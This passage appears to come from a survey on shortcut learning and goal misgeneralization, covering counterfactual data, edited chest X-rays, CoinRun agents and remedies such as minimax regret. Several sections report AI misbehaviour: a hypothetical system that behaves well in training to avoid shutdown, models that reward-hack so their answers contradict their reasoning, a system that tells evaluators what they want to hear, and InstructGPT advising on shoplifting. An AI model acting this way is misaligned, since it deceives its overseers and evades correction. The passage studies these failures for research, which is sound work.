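The network trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. The network trained only on edited reviews also did poorly on the originals, so the edited reviews probably contained cues of their own. Those cues may partly explain the 92.0% in the last row, and that network also had more training data. BERT lost less accuracy on edited reviews to begin with.

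The researchers had workers edit SNLI, the other large inference dataset, in the same way. A model given only the hypotheses labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly. After training on the combined data, it did hardly better than chance because the edits had largely cancelled the clues in the hypotheses.

Later work found that the benefit depends on what the editors change. Ravuru and Srivastava cited a 2022 study by Joshi and He on this point and kept their edited examples out of training for this reason. They also warned that such data can introduce new artifacts. More varied edits may help. Howard, Singer and colleagues (*NeuroCounterfactuals*, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings these improved classifiers more than the human edits did.

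### Adding a disease to an X-ray

RoentMod makes similar edits to medical images. It adds random noise to a real chest X-ray, then removes the noise in steps guided by a short description, such as "edema" (fluid in the lungs).

Two readers trained in radiology examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing which disease Cooke and colleagues had requested in each. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they saw the requested disease in 89% to 99% of images. The researchers dropped the other two diseases from later experiments. The realism score may be too high, because the readers had no real X-rays for comparison.

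The edits also added diseases that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with edema, which is medically plausible, but also in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases.

Cooke and colleagues then edited X-rays with no recorded disease to add one, and gave them to four public models. The edits also raised the models' scores for other diseases. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another. But some of the increases may be correct, since many of the edited images did show an enlarged heart. Editing an X-ray without adding any disease would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

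They also trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on NIH X-rays.

| Test images and model | Enlarged heart | Edema | Fluid around lungs | Pneumonia | Hernia | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, existing model | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| NIH, new model | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
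| Spanish hospital, existing model | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Spanish hospital, new model | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The average gain was 0.08 at the NIH and 0.03 in Spain. Removing a shortcut should help most where the shortcut stops working, so a larger gain at the NIH, where the training data came from, suggests another cause. The biggest improvements at the NIH were for edema and hernia, which each appeared in fewer than 0.5% of its X-rays. Extra examples of rare diseases may therefore explain much of the benefit.

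The new model was much less likely to treat one disease as evidence of another, but it learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. The researchers had added only one disease to each image, and the model tended to underestimate other diseases when one was present.

### How a search can go wrong

A group of images may have many errors by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 2,000 images, and its errors have no pattern. If a developer divides the images into 100 groups of 20, about four groups will still have an error rate of 25% or more. Checking the same group definition on new images guards against such coincidences, as *UNMASK* does with its held-out data.

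Detectors can give false alarms too. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran twelve detectors on artificial data without any shortcut, and three always reported one. Requiring seven of the twelve to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five reported a weak shortcut when the data contained one, so this rule would miss it.

An edit can change more than intended, as happened with the enlarged hearts, or less than intended. In one example from *UNMASK*, GPT-4o was asked to remove negation from a sentence but replaced "neither" with "cannot". The code checked for "can't" and "not" but missed "cannot", so it accepted the edit. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label.

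No search can show that its list of cues is complete. *UNMASK* finds only patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes most differences in topic and style. On CivilComments, its patterns included words for six of the dataset's eight demographic groups but missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a six-part collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test, and the researchers could not tell whether that part had no surface cues or only cues that their code could not express.

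Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, try to correct a language model without identifying the cue. They asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether hospital patients had each of 16 diseases whose diagnosis does not depend on gender. Changing the one word that stated the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

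Their method tracks how strongly the model favors "yes" or "no" from layer to layer. If the preference grows, the method reinforces it. If an early preference for "yes" hardly grows, the method pushes the answer towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong, so at those rates it improves accuracy only for a model that is wrong more than about 7% of the time. For hypertension, the most affected disease, the gender word still changed 38.0% of the answers, down from 53.5%. The researchers could measure this remaining effect only because they already suspected that gender influenced the answers.

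## Is goal misgeneralization the same failure?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn from a cue that merely accompanies its reward, much as an image classifier can learn from a background. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still made its way skillfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

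The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of it. Langosco and colleagues' maze task, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, needed more variety. Their agent kept using location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

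Finding out which wrong goal an agent has learned takes further experiments. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both describe the CoinRun agent's behavior, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different proxies for the coin.

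Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, the model asked a user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as $x + y - 3$. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were none, it tended to ask a needless question first. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user answered "6", it gave the correct sum. The prompt included the instruction to give the value once all variables were known, but the ten examples also fit the rule "always ask something first".

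### The case for a single account

These failures closely fit the account of shortcut learning. Two rules do equally well in training, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and examples on which the rules disagree can tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues describe their environments as underspecified. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback.

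In Shah and colleagues' general model, which doesn't refer to goals, two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Shah and colleagues also redescribe well-known image shortcuts as misgeneralized goals. They assign the goal "detect snow" to a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, and "detect the hospital" to the pneumonia detector of Zech and colleagues.

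One of their examples shows how similar the two descriptions are. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights that explain her past choices. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, but both her recorded choices were night flights because no other non-stop flights were available. The table uses invented flights to show one recorded choice and then a new one. Alice's true score is $-\text{cost} - 5\,\text{stops} - 3\,\text{night}$, and the assistant has learned $+\text{cost} - 5\,\text{stops} + 2\,\text{night}$.

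| Flight | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: non-stop, night, cost 7 | **−10** | **9** |
| Recorded: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Recorded: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, cost 5 | **−5** | 5 |
| New: non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | **11** |

Both scores pick the flight that Alice chose, but on the new list the assistant books the expensive night flight. The arithmetic is the same whether we call this a wrong goal or a linear classifier with two spurious features.

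### Ability and goal

Langosco and colleagues argue that failures of ability and failures of goal are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. A wrong label could result from either. An agent that dodges every enemy on its way to the wrong place gives much better evidence of skill than a wrong label does.

They make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One averages over possible goals $R$, and the other over fixed rules $d$ for acting:

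$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low but the goal explanation is the more probable one. In a small grid world, a policy that always went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorized a route and got stuck when started elsewhere had a probability of 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

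However, a classifier can have an ability that it doesn't use. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can be quickly tuned to do the task well. By that standard, Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks could already recognize birds, since a new last layer was enough to correct them.

More recent language models show the separation in their written answers. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 problems with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. It sometimes reached the right number in its written reasoning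 and chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this in 19% of cases according to an automatic check of the final number and in 66% according to a language model acting as judge. These figures differ widely, but both were far higher than after training on shuffled options. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut.

### Worse than acting at random

A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has broken down. In another case from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow a partner that did. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and was penalized repeatedly, although it could observe its rewards. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down,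 it got stuck.

Classifiers that rely on shortcuts can also do worse than chance, as BERT did on the HANS pairs where its rule gave the wrong answer, and as the standard network did on Colored MNIST when the link between color and label was reversed. Any rule that follows a cue will do worse than guessing when the cue points to the wrong answer. But a classifier's error is one wrong label, while an agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, as Langosco and colleagues point out. This difference makes goal misgeneralization more dangerous, but it doesn't mean the cause is different.

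### Shifts that the agent brings about

The change that makes a classifier fail usually comes from outside it, such as a new camera or hospital, but an agent can cause the change itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where apples added a point, monsters subtracted a point, and a shield destroyed any monster that ran into it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered levels without monsters and did not have this problem.

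In a second grid world, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. While it was still unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing.

Imitators such as the copycat driver also affect their later inputs, and even a purely predictive model can change its data once people act on its predictions, as the asthma rule would have done. So the relevant difference is between systems that affect their later inputs and systems that do not, and both kinds can learn shortcuts. This difference matters in practice because data that a clumsy agent collects cannot show what happens after a skilled one has cut down the forest.

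### Good behavior for strategic reasons

Shah and colleagues also describe two hypothetical, very knowledgeable systems. One does its task as intended, while the other has a different goal but behaves exactly like the first during training to avoid being shut down for bad behavior. No image shortcut works this way, since a network that labels birds by their background gives the same answers whether or not anyone is testing it.

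Two solutions still fit the training data, and the end of supervision is still a distribution shift, but describing the problem this way helps much less than it did with CoinRun. Researchers could expose the CoinRun agent by moving the coin, whereas to expose the strategic system they would have to create a situation that it mistook for an unsupervised one. Varied training data might only give it more occasions to behave well. Shah and colleagues suggest looking inside the model instead, since such a system must in some sense represent that its developers would object. This difference seems to deserve the most weight of the four, although their example is a thought experiment and none of their trained agents behaved this way.

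A related problem, dishonesty, can arise without a hostile goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, which they have measured, but not about sunshine, which they haven't. An honest system reports what it believes, while another system might give whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. The two can earn the same reward in training, even if every evaluation is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behavior can guarantee an honest system. This is like the star-and-moon problem, except that nobody can label the examples that would separate the two rules. Inductive bias could still make honesty the more likely result, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee.

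### Wrong goal or flawed reward?

Suppose the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level because they assumed the coin would be there. An agent that ran past a coin would then earn full reward, and the reward would be at fault. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward misspecification. The real agent received no reward when it missed the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how much reward the agent earns in the new situation, which is high if it is exploiting a flawed reward and low if its goal has misgeneralized.

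The test requires knowing what reward the behavior would have earned. Shah and colleagues could not determine this when InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer.

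Both faults can also occur in one system. In the robot feeding task of Tien and colleagues, the reward model learned a shortcut, and the robot then exploited the flawed reward.

### Is there a right generalization?

The word "misgeneralization" seems to imply that the training data have one correct extension and the agent missed it. The online essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects that the term also conflates two problems. An AI trained to make people happy might acquire a distorted concept of happiness, which it satisfies by locking people up and drugging them. Or it might have a mixture of other goals that happened to produce kind behavior in training. In the second case, the AI never had a concept of happiness to extend wrongly. The essay compares this to primates that invent condoms. Evolution selected the primates for reproductive fitness, but they were never trying to maximize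 it.

Several commenters defended the term. One argued that "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when a programmer says that software did the wrong thing. Another proposed "malgeneralization", for an outcome that is unwanted rather than incorrect. A third said that the "goal" only describes a system's behavior, and compared the CoinRun agent to a husky classifier that responds to snow. Shah and colleagues' definition also doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

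The programmer's point of view is the better reading. The same issue came up with spurious features, which also depend on what designers intend. The essay's distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because correcting a distorted concept differs from replacing a mixture of goals. One of the CoinRun researchers replied that the first case is misspecification rather than misgeneralization, because if the reward was for making people happy and the drugged people count as happy, the agent is doing well on its reward.

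### Which remedies carry over?

Of the remedies for shortcut learning in classifiers, more varied training carries over best to goal misgeneralization, as the experiments with randomly placed coins show. It has the same weakness in both cases, which is that someone must first think of what to vary, such as the coin's position. Further training on unbiased data is less dependable. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with shuffled answer options. Some recovered on math, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects.

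Worst-case training can reduce the need to guess what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, train an agent on the levels where it has the most regret. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

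Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in one of every thousand levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within a tolerance of 0.01 of the best average return could therefore produce that agent. The researchers prove that this is possible whenever such levels are rarer than the tolerance. They also prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within the tolerance of the minimum possible is also within the tolerance of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

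Using regret also avoids a problem with plain worst-case training. A level that no policy can solve has a low return, so an adversary that minimises return would keep choosing it, much as CVaR concentrates on mislabelled images. An adversary that maximises regret would not, because the level's regret is zero. In maze experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, though they sometimes failed too. Like group DRO, they need examples in which the proxy differs from the true goal, and a reward that is correct on those examples.

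Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) adapted a remedy from classification to the game *CoinRun*. The remedy trains several models to rely on different features and then chooses among them. Their agent learned on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the correct reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 new levels.

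| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human feedback | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is needed because an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way. Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement because the agent's lead over random moves was 16.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the standard agent. The gain over standard training was 12.6 points, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. They don't report how well an agent trained with the true reward on such levels would do, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains. The result is also difficult to reproduce because ACE is proprietary. Still, the experiment shows that unlabelled examples from the new situation can reveal an ambiguity that a person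 can then resolve with one answer.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

If inductive bias determines which goal an agent learns, measuring that bias should let us predict the goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that search a maze for an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two, one after the other. The basic set had 108 agents, each with its own training history, and another 190 trained with a distracting object in some stages. They then put every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 attempts.

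The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the favorite in 90% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses mattered most, and black, the color of the maze walls, least. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature, which resembles gradient starvation in classifiers.

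To predict these preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young describe an agent by ten numbers $w$ instead of its 4.8 million parameters. An object's features are a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, and its value is $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn each feature and confuse it with others. The model predicts that an agent reaches a lone object with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. It then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make the agent reach its goal more often. If all values start at zero and the agent trains fully on goal $g$, another object's value relative to the goal's is

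$$\frac{v'}{v_g} = \frac{\phi' \cdot S S^\top \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot S S^\top \phi_g}.$$

With the matrix that Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring 25%, so the agent should prefer the blue cross. The formula also explains why an old goal persists, because training on a new one changes $w$ only in a direction that depends on the new goal's features.

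The model correctly predicted which object an agent favored in 87.7% of cases with a clear preference. Excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.0%. A version given only the last training stage scored 77.3% on the first measure, so earlier training clearly matters. The order of the stages matters much less, since a version that didn't use it scored 87.1%. Brown and Young fitted the model to these same agents, but its predictions were nearly as accurate for agents they had held out.

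In a maze task of Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. The particular biases Brown and Young found may not apply elsewhere, because they used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. Their method also needs a list of the features that might matter and many similar agents from which to estimate $S$. Both are easy to obtain for colored shapes in a maze, but a developer training a large language model has neither.
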